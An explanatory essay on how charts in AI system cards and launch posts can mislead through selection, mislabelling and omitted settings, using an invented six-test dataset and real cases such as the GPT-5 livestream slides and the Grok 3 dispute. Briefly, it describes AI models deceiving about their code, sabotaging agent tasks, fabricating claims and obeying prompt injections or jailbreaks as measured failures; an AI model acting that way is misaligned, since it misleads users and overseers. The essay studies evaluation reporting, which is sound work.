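# Misleading charts in AI evaluation and safety reports

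## How test results become a published chart

A chart is misleading if a competent reader, reading it normally, would draw a conclusion that the data do not support, even if every number in it is correct. Such charts matter in artificial intelligence because the companies that build the leading models also run most of the published tests on them, and present many of the results as charts comparing a new model with an older one or a rival's. Some of these charts show how well a model writes code or answers questions, and others show how often it does something its developer does not want, such as helping with a crime.

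Before a chart appears in a report, someone runs a model on hundreds of tasks, a person or a program marks the answers, and several people decide along the way what to keep.

### System cards and launch posts

A developer usually publishes two documents on the day it releases a major model. The system card, which some developers call a "model card", is a long report on the model's tests, limits and safety findings. The launch post is a web page that announces the model, with a few headline charts or tables, some praise from early customers, and the price.

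The two differ greatly in size. For example, the company Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and the contents list of the model's *System Card* (2026) runs to page 246. About a hundred of those pages deal with safety behaviour. They cover how the model responds to harmful requests, how it behaves as an agent (using tools and taking actions over many steps), and whether it does what its developers and users intend, which the field calls alignment. The chapter on capabilities has around forty headings that name a test. This is only a rough guide to the number of figures, since one figure can cover several tests and one test can fill several figures.

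In the text of its launch post for the same model, Anthropic introduces one comparison table, on coding, agentic skills, reasoning and practical office work, and sends readers to the system card for the rest. It covers safety in two short paragraphs. In one, it says Opus 4.8 is around four times less likely than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, to let flaws in its own code pass without mentioning them. In the other, it says the model's rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, are substantially lower than those of Opus 4.7. Both claims have a basis in the system card.

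The card's opening summary also says that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for instance against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Anthropic adds that its safeguards close the gap in practice. The text of the post leaves out the drop in robustness, so Anthropic disclosed it prominently but only in the longer of the two documents.

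Some selection of this kind is reasonable, because readers don't want a 246-page announcement. But a developer choosing from about forty capability tests and a hundred pages of safety findings could write many accurate launch posts that leave different impressions.

Far more people presumably read the post than the card, and even specialists do not read the whole card. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one Anthropic model with different safeguards, has 319 pages, and its reviewer admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* to skipping parts of it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he has reviewed so many system cards that he now concentrates on what is new. This is sensible for an expert, but it means that sections resembling those in the previous card get less scrutiny. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project condenses system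 cards into trading cards that people can use to compare the safety evidence for different models and look for gaps in the reporting.

Researchers also use the cards as a source of data. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared 34 models from ten developers using scores from model cards, technical reports and leaderboards, without running any tests himself. He notes that developers report most such scores themselves and independent verification comes weeks to months after release. Outside evaluators sometimes examine a model earlier. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), several did so before that model's release, including the testing organisation METR. Still, in the first days after a launch, when most press coverage appears, the developer's own charts make up much of the available evidence.

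### What a score consists of

Behind each bar or point on such a chart stands a score, and a score has four parts.

The items are the individual questions or tasks. A run is one attempt by the model at the items. The grader decides whether each attempt succeeded, and may be a fixed rule, a program that executes the model's code, a second AI model, or a person. The test setting is everything else that affects the result, apart from the model: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort (how much computation the model spends before it answers), and whether the developer's safeguards were on or off. It also includes the harness, the software that runs the model on the test and gives it tools and memory.

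If a model does the unwanted thing on k of n items in a single run, its failure rate is k/n, and lower is better. With several attempts per item, the developer has to choose a rule for combining the results, and that choice can affect the score more than the model does. Suppose a model solves each task in a set with probability 0.2 on any one attempt, and gets five independent attempts. The average over attempts is 20%. The share of tasks it solves at least once in five attempts, called pass@5, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both figures are correct, but as *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports* (Samadi, 2026) points out, success within five attempts does not mean the same thing as first-attempt reliability.

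*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's launch post for a model released in July 2026, plots results on Frontier-Bench, a test on which Anthropic reports software engineering performance. According to a footnote, Anthropic ran the test itself, using a harness called mini-SWE-agent, and averaged the scores over five attempts per task. When the safety filters refused a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 handled it instead, so a point labelled "Opus 5" may include some work by another model. This is a reasonable way to test a product that customers will use with the same fallback, but readers can't tell from the label that a fallback was used.

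Readers need to know whether test results include a model's safeguards. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic states that its results include them unless it specifies otherwise. For Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, the company tested how the model behaves as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards applied in the finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated, but this is not the refusal rate of the finished product. Conversely, Samadi warns that if a table gives only results with safeguards on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the filters around it.

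When the test is an attack, the setting includes the attacker. Samadi cites a Google DeepMind report on defending its Gemini models against prompt injection. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, attacks that adapted to the defence did at least as well as attacks that did not. A reader can learn little from an attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed in making a model misbehave) without knowing how hard the attackers tried.

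### An invented data set

The running example below uses invented data so that readers can see exactly what a chart keeps and what it loses. An imaginary company runs six safety tests on its old model, A, and its new model, B. Each model attempts each item once, in the same test setting. The figures are failure rates, with the number of failures in brackets.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Items | Old model A | New model B |
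|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | The model helps with a plainly harmful request | 1,000 | 4% (40) | 2% (20) |
| Jailbreaks | The model helps after someone words the request so as to get round its training | 200 | 20% (40) | 26% (52) |
| Prompt injection | The model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 400 | 12% (48) | 7% (28) |
| Fabricated claims | The model states something it has made up as fact | 500 | 10% (50) | 9% (45) |
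| Deception in coding | The model gives a false account of the code it wrote | 50 | 16% (8) | 24% (12) |
| Sabotage in agent tasks | The model deliberately damages the work it was given | 40 | 5% (2) | 10% (4) |

### From log to screenshot

Suppose model B's prompt-injection result, 28 failures out of 400, gets all the way from the test computer to somebody's phone.

The chart starts as a log of test results, with one record per item. Each record holds the page or file the model read, the instruction hidden in it, what the model did, and the grader's verdict. Anyone with the log can check whether its 28 failures came from one type of attack or many, whether they were serious, and whether the grader judged them correctly.

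An analyst then adds up the verdicts and enters "7%" in a table, next to "12%" for model A. The table leaves out the individual cases, the types of attack and any verdicts that the grader found hard. A column or note usually still gives the number of items. In Samadi's view, even a table can make a safety claim look more settled than the test allows, because the numbers are in neat rows.

For the system card, somebody turns the table into a figure. The two percentages become two bars, perhaps with error bars for statistical uncertainty. The counts are usually left out, and the test setting moves to a caption or a nearby paragraph. Drawing the figure can also introduce mistakes. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records that, two days after publication, Anthropic corrected the model name on figures in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable". The changelog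 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 records a bigger correction, to a figure of results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Bars can't show which set of questions a score comes from, and these had shown scores on the public test questions. Anthropic replaced the figure with one showing scores on a semi-private set.

The launch post comes after the card and leaves out most of the card's results. If it includes the prompt-injection test, the bars will probably appear beside a few other selected results, with fewer comparison models and in the company's colours. Details of the setting shrink to a footnote at the bottom of a long page, like the one on Frontier-Bench. The surrounding text also differs from the card's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, opens with a list of achievements and puts its sections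 on performance and on science and engineering before the one on safety and alignment.

Finally, a journalist or a user copies the image without the footnote or the link to the system card. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reprinted a launch chart for the test Terminal-Bench 4.0 with only a one-sentence description of what the test measures and a credit to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reprinted a chart for a test of whether a model can rediscover known software vulnerabilities. Its caption gives only the chart's name, "CVE Rediscovery", and the source. The article, unlike its caption, reports that there were 1,829 vulnerabilities, of which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%.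 But an image can be shared without its article, and later corrections do not reach existing copies, so a screenshot of one of the Fable figures from the first two days would still have "Mythos" on it.

By this last stage, the imaginary company's result is two bars, 12% and 7%, and the words "prompt injection". The person looking at the phone would have to open other documents to learn about the 400 items, the grader and the types of attack.

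### Shapes before labels

A chart lets readers compare numbers by eye, without arithmetic. They compare lengths from a shared baseline in a bar chart and positions along a scale in a dot plot, and they read the slope in a line chart as a rate of change. People do this quickly and well. They can take in the relative heights of six bars more or less at a glance, but they have to read text, such as the labels, a few words at a time.

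Readers see the shapes in a chart first and can draw a conclusion before checking what the chart measures. With the axis starting at zero, they see at once that model B's bar for prompt injection is a little over half as tall as model A's. They need the axis title to know whether shorter is better, since lower is better for failure rates and higher is better for coding scores, and a launch post may well put both kinds of chart on the same page. The same two bars would also result from 12 and 7 failures in a test of 100 items. Readers can distinguish that test from one of a different size only by the text or an error bar, and they may not look for either once they have drawn a conclusion.

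## What makes a chart misleading, as opposed to false or misread

People call a chart misleading when its bars are the wrong height, when they think its maker was trying to fool them, and sometimes when they read it too fast. These are different faults, and a check that finds one of them can miss the others.

A chart is misleading if a competent reader, reading it normally, would draw a conclusion that the data don't support. A competent reader knows how a bar chart works and what a percentage is, but may know nothing about AI testing. Reading normally means looking at the shapes, title, axis labels, legend and caption, without opening a 246-page system card to check them. The data are all the results the publisher had on the question, including those it left out of the chart, so that the definition covers charts that mislead by omission.

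Suppose the imaginary company with old model A and new model B publishes a bar chart titled "Model B is safer". The chart shows both models' failure rates for harmful requests, prompt injection and fabricated claims. Every bar has the right height and label, and B's bar is always shorter than A's. A competent reader concludes that B is safer. But B did worse than A on jailbreaks, deception in coding and sabotage, which the chart leaves out. The chart is misleading because the company's results don't support the reader's conclusion.

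A chart is false if its drawing or labels contradict the data. If someone at the company types "2.6%" instead of "26%" above B's jailbreak bar, or draws that bar shorter than A's, the chart is false. Researchers often count such charts as misleading, as *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) does with bars whose heights do not match their values. The distinction is still useful because anyone can identify a false chart by checking it against the table of results, without having to judge how readers will interpret it. Checking the chart of three tests this way would reveal no errors.

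A deceptive chart is one that somebody made to mislead readers. A chart that shows three of six test results is deceptive if an employee saw all six and dropped three to hide them from readers, but the same chart is not deceptive if she plotted those three because they were the only tests that had finished by the deadline.

A chart is misread when the reader is at fault. Suppose the company plots the jailbreak results, 20% for A and 26% for B, on an axis labelled "Failure rate (lower is better)". A reader who concludes that B resists jailbreaks better because its bar is taller has ignored a clear label.

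A chart can be false, misleading and deceptive at once. Only "misleading" and "misread" exclude each other when applied to the same conclusion, because a normal reading either leads to that conclusion or doesn't.

### Hard cases

Some false charts mislead almost nobody. PolicyViz's *10 Ways to Mislead with Data Visualization* (2023) includes a television graphic of seasonal snowfall, with a short snowman labelled 7.1 inches for Milwaukee and a taller one labelled 101.6 inches for Buffalo. Buffalo had about fourteen times as much snow, but the snowmen differ in size by far less. The drawing is badly wrong, but the labels are correct and the numbers are so far apart that few viewers will be misled about the snowfall.

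*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* includes a chart on the border between misleading and misread. It is a bar chart of COVID-19 cases in five counties, with the bars ordered by size instead of date, so that cases seem to be falling. I think the chart is misleading, even though the dates are on the axis, because readers of a chart with dates along the bottom normally expect time to run from left to right, and they are entitled to. A label that contradicts a strong convention does not cancel the impression the convention creates.

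A bad chart can still lead to a true conclusion. Suppose model B had beaten model A on all six tests, and the company had plotted only the three with the biggest gains. "Model B is safer" would be a fair reading of the data, but the chart would still be misleading because it would exaggerate how much safer B is. So it usually helps to say which conclusion a chart is misleading about.

### Whether intent matters

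The maker's intent is hard to work out from a finished chart. Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, list nine reasons behind misleading charts, five deliberate and four not. One deliberate reason is to persuade readers by removing context they need, such as labels, explanations and legends. One of the other four is leaving out the same context by accident, which could produce an identical chart. Blasilli and Angelini also note that a designer may truncate an axis, so that it does not start at zero, either to manipulate readers or by mistake.

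One reason to leave intent out of the definition is practical. If only deliberately deceptive charts counted as misleading, nobody outside the company could call a chart misleading without evidence of intent, such as internal emails. Another reason is that the reader ends up with the same false belief either way. A hospital that picks model B because of the three-test chart faces the same risk of jailbreaks whether the employee meant to deceive or was in a hurry.

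The best argument for caring about intent is that it affects what people should do next. When a misleading chart could influence a decision, PolicyViz treats it as grounds for suspicion of the person or organisation behind it as well as of the chart, and asks whether the cause was error, ignorance or design. This seems reasonable. A slip calls for better proofreading, but a company that hid three bad results needs outside scrutiny, and its other charts deserve less trust. The publisher's intent doesn't change whether the chart misleads, though. A publisher can even try to deceive and fail, for instance by stretching an axis to exaggerate a gain but labelling it so clearly that nobody is fooled. A pattern across many charts is also better evidence of motive than a single chart, which seldom settles the question.

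### Visualization mirages

In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) proposed a closely related idea, the visualization mirage. This is a chart that seems, on a cursory reading, to support a message that a closer look at the chart, its data or the analysis would refute or cast serious doubt on. They list deceit, accident and carelessness as possible causes, so their definition doesn't require intent either.

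They work through an example with a dataset on energy use by country from 2000 to 2012. A line chart of the world total drops sharply in 2012 because the dataset has far fewer records for that year than for earlier ones, but an analyst might take the drop for a worldwide turn to sustainability. If the analyst tries to fix this by plotting the average per country instead, energy use shoots up in 2012, because the only countries left with figures are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy than the rest. Both charts plot the dataset correctly but give a wrong impression of how energy use changed.

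Bar charts can produce mirages too. McNutt and colleagues show that the same pair of bars can result from a solid difference between two groups, a single extreme value, a repeated value that may be a data-entry error, or a very small sample. In the invented data, model B's bar for deception in coding is 50% taller than model A's, at 24% against 16%. But the test has only 50 items, so the gap is just four items, which is too few to justify concluding from the bars that B is the more deceptive model.

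Mirages differ slightly from misleading charts. A mirage can arise from a cursory reading, which is less careful than a normal one. The person who took the taller jailbreak bar for the better result has seen a mirage, but the chart itself isn't misleading, because a second look at the axis would correct the mistake. The definition of a mirage is also narrower in one respect. McNutt and colleagues exclude visibly broken charts, because a viewer who can see that something is wrong has no reason to believe the message. They also point out that a mirage depends on the reader's task. A poorly chosen scale might mislead someone looking for a correlation but not someone looking for the highest value.

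The idea is useful mainly as a test. A reader writes down the message a chart seems to support, then checks it against the data.

### The GPT-5 livestream

Probably the best-known false charts in AI are from OpenAI's livestreamed launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. As the data-visualization site FlowingData describes, a benchmark slide about five minutes in had a bar for 69.1% that was the same height as a bar for 30.8%, when it should have been more than twice as tall. A bar for 52.8% was taller than the one for 69.1%, when it should have been about three quarters as tall. Half an hour in, a slide on deception had a bar for 50.0% that was shorter than a bar for 47.4%.

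The two slides contain different mistakes. The benchmark slide had the right numbers but the wrong bars. The deception slide gave GPT-5's deception rate as 50.0%, while OpenAI's blog post gives it as 16.5%. Since 16.5% is lower than the other model's 47.4%, the bars showed the two models in the right order, and the number was wrong. A viewer who relied on the numbers would have been misinformed only by the deception slide, and one who relied on the bars only by the benchmark slide.

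OpenAI's explanation fits this. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that the numbers were accurate but the bar charts were wrong, and that on another slide the numbers were wrong. He blamed mistakes by people who were working late and very tired. The company apologised and corrected the charts in its blog post.

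Tech.co writes that an AI company would hardly want to admit that its own model had made such a mistake, and that for now people have to take Altman's word. It also writes that the charts made GPT-5 seem better than it was, including at avoiding deception, but the 50.0% label made GPT-5 look about three times as deceptive as OpenAI's own figure did. A company trying to fool people would not have chosen that number, so tired staff are a believable cause, at least for the deception slide.

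Both slides were false regardless of how people interpreted them, but whether they also misled people depends on how people viewed them. In a still image, viewers can easily notice that the bars and numbers disagree, which makes the slide similar to the visibly broken charts that McNutt and colleagues exclude. Livestream viewers saw each slide only briefly, and some probably remembered the bar heights.

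### A dishonesty rate of 80%

A wrong label on a neatly drawn figure is harder to spot, because nothing in the picture looks odd. In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. One test in the card measures honesty with questions about invented concepts, asked both directly ("Does X exist?") and in a way that assumes the concept is real ("How is X typically applied?"). A model counts as dishonest if it rejects the concept when asked directly but answers the indirect question as if the concept were real.

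The caption of the figure for this test labels the result a "dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80%. Taken literally, this would make it the most dishonest model in the comparison. But in the text just below, Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview was the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises. Mythos Preview also has the highest bars in a figure two pages later in the card, captioned "Hallucination rate", although according to the text it had the lowest rate in both settings tested. Both figures very likely show the share of good answers under a label for bad ones. Another figure on the same page as the first is captioned "Honesty rate", so somebody may have mixed up two conventions, but this is a guess.

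Anthropic left both captions unchanged when it first revised the card on 8 April, a day after publication. The changelog lists four changes, including corrections to two misspelt model names and to a quotation that came from a different model, but it mentions neither figure. Anthropic revised the card again on 14 April and may have fixed the captions then. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a reader's web guide to the card, gives the 80.0% as an honesty rate, against 76.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. That may reflect a corrected caption, but the guide's author could also have worked it out from the text.

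Correcting the caption would make the hallucination figure true, but the figure could still mislead. Anthropic notes in the text that the prompts were picked for Opus 4.6's tendency to hallucinate, which raises that model's hallucination rate. Readers who see only the figure will naturally attribute the whole gap between the two models to improvement. A proofreader checking the figure against the results would find the wrong caption but have no reason to object to the comparison.

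### What the changelogs record

Changelogs give some idea of how often Anthropic corrects its figures. The changelogs in five system cards published between November 2025 and June 2026, including the one for Mythos Preview, each record at least one correction, and at least two of them record corrections to figures. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed the model name on several figures and corrected its description of the results in another. Many of the other changes are tiny. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%, and for Opus 4.8, it changed a phrase about a token limit, the cap on how much text the model may process.

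The most serious correction is in the card for Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic replaced the card's ARC-AGI-1 figure, it also disclosed that it had trained the model on a reshuffled mix of the benchmark's public training and test questions. The first version of the card had mentioned only the training questions, and readers could not have discovered the omission by measuring the chart's bars. A high score on questions that may have been in a model's training data is weak evidence that the model can solve new ones.

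The changelogs give only a minimum count of errors, because they list only those that somebody noticed and the company agreed to change. The Mythos Preview captions stayed uncorrected through at least one round of corrections. A developer that published no changelog would look better than Anthropic on this measure without being any more careful.

### Charts that break no rule

Many of these faults leave signs that a careful reader could find, such as a bar that doesn't match its number or a caption that doesn't match the text. But a study of charts on social media suggests that most misleading uses of charts leave no such signs.

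In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023) collected 2.2 billion tweets about COVID-19 from May 2020 to September 2021. They took a random sample of English-language tweets with images, used machine-learning models to pick out those likely to contain a chart, and checked about 34,000 of them by hand, which left 9,958 posts with a relevant chart. Most were neutral, such as updates on case numbers, but 1,539 used the chart to argue for an opinion, for example that restrictions were unnecessary. The researchers classed an opinion post as misleading if the person who wrote it made a significant error in reasoning from the chart, and 1,291 (84%) met that standard. Among posts against measures such as masks and vaccination, 95% were misleading, compared with 62% of posts in favour of them.

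They also checked the charts for violations of common design rules, including truncated axes, two different value axes in one chart, and quantities drawn as areas or volumes. Only 11% of the misleading posts contained such a violation, which leaves roughly 1,150 whose charts broke none of the rules. The share was similar among posts without reasoning errors, at 13%. The post's author had misread the chart in just ten posts.

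*How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023), the Visualization Design Lab researchers' summary of their own study, includes a typical case. A Twitter user posted charts showing that Iceland, where 81% of people were vaccinated, had far more COVID-19 cases than Nigeria, where 1.2% were, and implied that the vaccines did not work. The user had not altered the figures, but Iceland tested at roughly 200 times Nigeria's rate, so it was bound to find more of its cases.

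These results depend on which charts are sampled. Lisnic and colleagues compare their sample with an earlier collection of 1,143 charts that people had tagged as misleading, in which 57% had problems of design or perception. The difference is unsurprising, since people tag the faults they can see. Some research definitions have the same bias. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025), a paper on automatic detection, defines misleading charts as those that break design principles. By that definition, about nine in ten of the misleading posts on Twitter would not count.

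Applying this to AI reports calls for caution. One researcher did the final classification of all the posts, on a subject people felt strongly about. The posts came from individuals arguing in public, not from companies reporting their own tests. More than half of the opinion posts used screenshots of existing charts, many from government or data websites, and such a chart could be sound on its original page and mislead only with the new text beside it. That last point does apply to AI reports, though. A competent reader reads the headline along with the chart, so a figure that is harmless in a system card can mislead in a launch post.

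The study also exposed a problem with judging charts by what readers would conclude. Four annotators first rated 400 posts for how deceptive they were, but their agreement score was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum is 0.67. The team dropped these ratings and relied on what people had written about the charts. Sensible people can therefore disagree about whether a chart is misleading, and the only good way to settle it is to ask readers what they think the chart means. *‘Yeah, this graph doesn't show that’* (Lisnic, Lex and Kogan, 2024) found that posts with misleading charts drew more replies pointing out fallacies and caveats than accurate posts did, though these replies only help people who read them.

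Checking that the charts in an AI report are drawn correctly is therefore not enough. A proofreader with the results could have caught the errors in the GPT-5 bars and the Mythos Preview captions in a few minutes. But they would approve the imaginary company's chart of three tests, because every bar is correct. They could object only if they knew that the company had run three other tests.

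## Showing some plots and leaving out others

Selection means leaving out some of the available tests, models, settings or periods. A reader can detect it only by comparing the chart with the missing results, which may be a hundred pages away in a system card or unpublished.

### What a publisher can leave out

The imaginary company's chart titled "Model B is safer" leaves out three tests. The company could get a similar effect while showing every test, by choosing which earlier model to compare B with. Suppose it has released five models, the last two being A and B, and their failure rates on the jailbreak test, in order of release, were 31%, 18%, 22%, 20% and 26%. B would look like an improvement if the chart compared it with only the first model, even though it failed more often than the other three.

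The choice of period can also change the trend a chart shows. A line that starts with the first model falls unevenly from 31% to 26%. If the company starts the line one model later, it rises from 18% to 26%.

The model in the chart may also differ from the one people use. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which most rivals scored around 2%. The following April, the research organisation Epoch AI tested o3, which scored closer to 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* explains that the December result came from a prerelease version and that the set of problems had since changed. Both scores may therefore be correct, but someone deciding whether to pay for the released model needed Epoch's.

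Publishers also choose the metric, including what counts as success. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reportedly includes a test in which the model tries to break into the Firefox browser with its safeguards switched off. Opus 4.8 produced a fully working attack on 8.8% of targets, against 1.2% for Opus 4.7, and got most of the way on 68.8%, against 35.2%. The new model's success rate is therefore about seven times the old one's if only a fully working attack counts, but about twice the old one's if getting most of the way counts.

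The choices about what to plot multiply. If a company has 12 tests, three possible comparison models, and results with safeguards on and off, it can draw 72 different pairs of bars, all of them accurate.

### Three tests out of six

The imaginary company could choose three of its six tests in 20 ways. Model B did better on three of the six and worse on the other three, so one of the 20 possible charts shows B better on all three tests, and one shows it worse on all three. Nine show B better on two tests and worse on one, and nine show it better on one and worse on two. A rival could publish the results for jailbreaks, deception and sabotage under the title "Model B is less safe", and its chart would be as accurate as the company's.

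The company could produce the flattering chart without bad intentions. An employee might plot the three tests with the most items because large tests give more reliable results. These are harmful requests (1,000 items), fabricated claims (500) and prompt injection (400), which happen to be the three tests that B won. A colleague who thinks a safety chart should cover the most alarming behaviour might pick jailbreaks, deception and sabotage instead, and get the opposite picture. Both rules are sensible, and someone who has already seen the results could choose either without noticing that the results had influenced her.

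### Four wins out of twelve

Real companies run many more than six tests, which makes favourable results easier to find. Suppose a company compares two equally safe models, one new and one old, on 12 independent tests. Each test is equally likely to favour either model, and there are no ties. The tests can come out in 2¹², or 4,096, equally likely ways. The new model wins fewer than four tests in 299 of these (1 with no wins, 12 with one, 66 with two and 220 with three). It wins at least four in the other 3,797, or 93%.

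A company that runs twelve tests can almost always fill a chart with four on which its new model did better, even if the model is no safer. If the company had named four tests before running them, that model would have had only a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of doing better on all four. The two charts could look identical, but four wins are fairly good evidence of an improvement if the company chose the tests in advance and almost none if it picked them from the twelve afterwards.

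A company can often make the same chart for a new model that is worse than the old one. If the new model has only a 0.3 probability of beating the old one on each test, it will still win at least four of the 12 tests about half the time.

Real tests are not independent, since a model that is good at refusing harmful requests will often be good at resisting jailbreaks too. This makes 93% too high an estimate for a real report. If all 12 tests always agreed, the new model would win all of them or none, and the chance of finding at least four wins would drop to 50%. But the calculation also assumes only one comparison model and one setting per test, and system cards usually include more than 12 tests. With 40 independent tests, roughly the number in the capabilities chapter for Opus 4.8, a model no better than its predecessor would win at least ten in more than 99.9% of cases.

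### Choosing data sets in forecasting

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of data sets can affect which forecasting methods look best. Forecasting researchers use past values of something, such as sales or traffic, to predict future ones, and they typically test a new method on three to six data sets. Roque and colleagues ranked 13 methods by the size of their errors on 13 commonly used data sets. They then checked which methods a researcher could present as the best by reporting only a smaller group of those data sets.

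With three data sets, more than half of the 13 methods could come first, and 92% could make the top three. With four, 46% (six methods) could come first, and 77% could make the top three. Using six data sets instead of four did not reduce the share that could make the top three, which was still 77%.

Two of the neural-network methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the data set. Yet a researcher could have presented Informer as the best method on up to five data sets, and TCN on up to six. In those charts, they would have looked much like NHITS, which did well across the whole collection.

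These are the best cases for a researcher who searches every possible group of data sets, and there are 715 ways to choose four from 13. A researcher who picks four at random will usually get a less favorable result. Roque and colleagues count random choices of unrepresentative data as cherry-picking too, which is reasonable because a researcher who happens to pick four convenient data sets reaches the same false conclusion as one who searched for them. They found that using six data sets instead of three cuts the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40%.

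An earlier demonstration used a method that its inventors knew to be worthless. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes a public collection of data sets for sorting time series into categories. A standard baseline method gives each new series the category of the most similar series in the training data. Dau and colleagues changed this method only by throwing away the first quarter of each series before comparing them. They then wrote a mock research report on their "novel FQT algorithm", with a table showing that FQT made fewer errors than the baseline on all 20 data sets listed, by up to 6.8 percentage points.

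Every number in the mock table was true. But the archive had 85 data sets at the time, and FQT beat the baseline by at least one percentage point on only 19 of them. Its losses also tended to be bigger than its wins. On a data set of medical images, its accuracy was 23 points lower than the baseline's.

Dau and colleagues admit that readers of a full paper would have seen that deleting a quarter of the data is a silly idea. They add that many methods help slightly on a few data sets and do harm on most, and that researchers could make many of these methods sound plausible. Readers of an AI launch post have even less information, because the description of a new model seldom lets them judge whether it should be safer than the last one.

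### Whether readers notice

Selection would do less damage if readers routinely asked what a chart leaves out. *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023) presents a test of how well people cope with misleading charts. The test covers 11 kinds of fault, including cherry-picking, which the paper defines as displaying only a subset of the data. This can mislead people who have to draw a conclusion about the whole. In the study, 497 people each answered 15 questions about well-made charts and 15 about misleading ones. On average, they answered 80% of the questions about well-made charts correctly, but only 39% of those about misleading charts.

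Cherry-picking ranked between the three hardest faults, which included missing data, and the two easiest. One cherry-picking question shows a line chart of average book prices in a city from 1997 to 2012 and asks for the trend from 1960 to 2020. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the chart.

Cherry-picking is easier to notice in the CALVI test than in a launch post. The test question mentions 1960 and 2020, so a careful person can see that the chart's axis doesn't cover the whole period, and Ge and colleagues deliberately included only faults that people can detect by looking. A launch post that charts three of six safety tests has no gap where the other three should be, and usually nothing nearby to remind the reader that they exist. People who missed the cherry-picking in the test would presumably miss it in a launch post too, and so would many of those who caught it.

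Asking an AI model to check the chart may not help much either. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models did better than people on ordinary chart-reading questions, but they struggled to identify misleading charts unless the prompt pointed them towards the problem. Newer models may be better at this, but they still can't report results they haven't been shown.

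### Grok 3 and the missing score

In February 2025, people argued publicly about a score missing from the launch chart for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had compared Grok 3 with rivals on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% with a setting called cons@64.

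In this setting, the model answers each question 64 times, and its most frequent answer counts as final. This can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. It will probably fail on a single attempt, but over 64 attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, so the question counts as solved.

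Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores in both settings, along with a score for OpenAI's o3-mini (high).

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Missing from xAI's chart, according to critics |

An OpenAI employee complained that xAI had left out the cons@64 score for o3-mini (high). Grok 3 seems to win when its 93.3% with 64 attempts is shown next to o3-mini (high)'s 86.6% with one, but it loses by more than nine points when both models get one attempt. The order of xAI's own two models also depends on the number of attempts, with Grok 3 mini ahead on one and Grok 3 ahead on 64.

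Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the accusation "Completely Wrong" and told OpenAI's side that xAI had "just used the same method you guys used", according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*. TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025) reports his argument that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with each other. He may have been right about OpenAI's charts, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to know which company's model is better at mathematics.

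TechCrunch also describes a chart by a "more neutral party", who plotted cons@64 scores for nearly every model. This person thought that Grok looked good in it and that OpenAI's single-attempt score for o3-mini (high) deserved more scrutiny. The complaint has some merit because "high" refers to reasoning effort, and one attempt by this model may take much more computation than one attempt by another. Giving every model the same number of attempts therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The safest chart would have shown both single-attempt and cons@64 scores for every model, with a visible blank wherever a score was missing.

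To its credit, xAI states the setting in the same sentence as the 93.3% figure. It was also willing to publish a narrow loss. A table further down its post, which gives results without extended reasoning, shows Google's Gemini 2.0 beating Grok 3 by 44.3% to 43.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

### Safeguards on or off

In the Opus 4.8 card, one cybersecurity score reportedly falls from 78.8% to 1.0% when Anthropic switches the model's safeguards on. A higher score means the model is better at carrying out attacks. A publisher could make the product look dangerous or nearly harmless by showing only one of the two scores.

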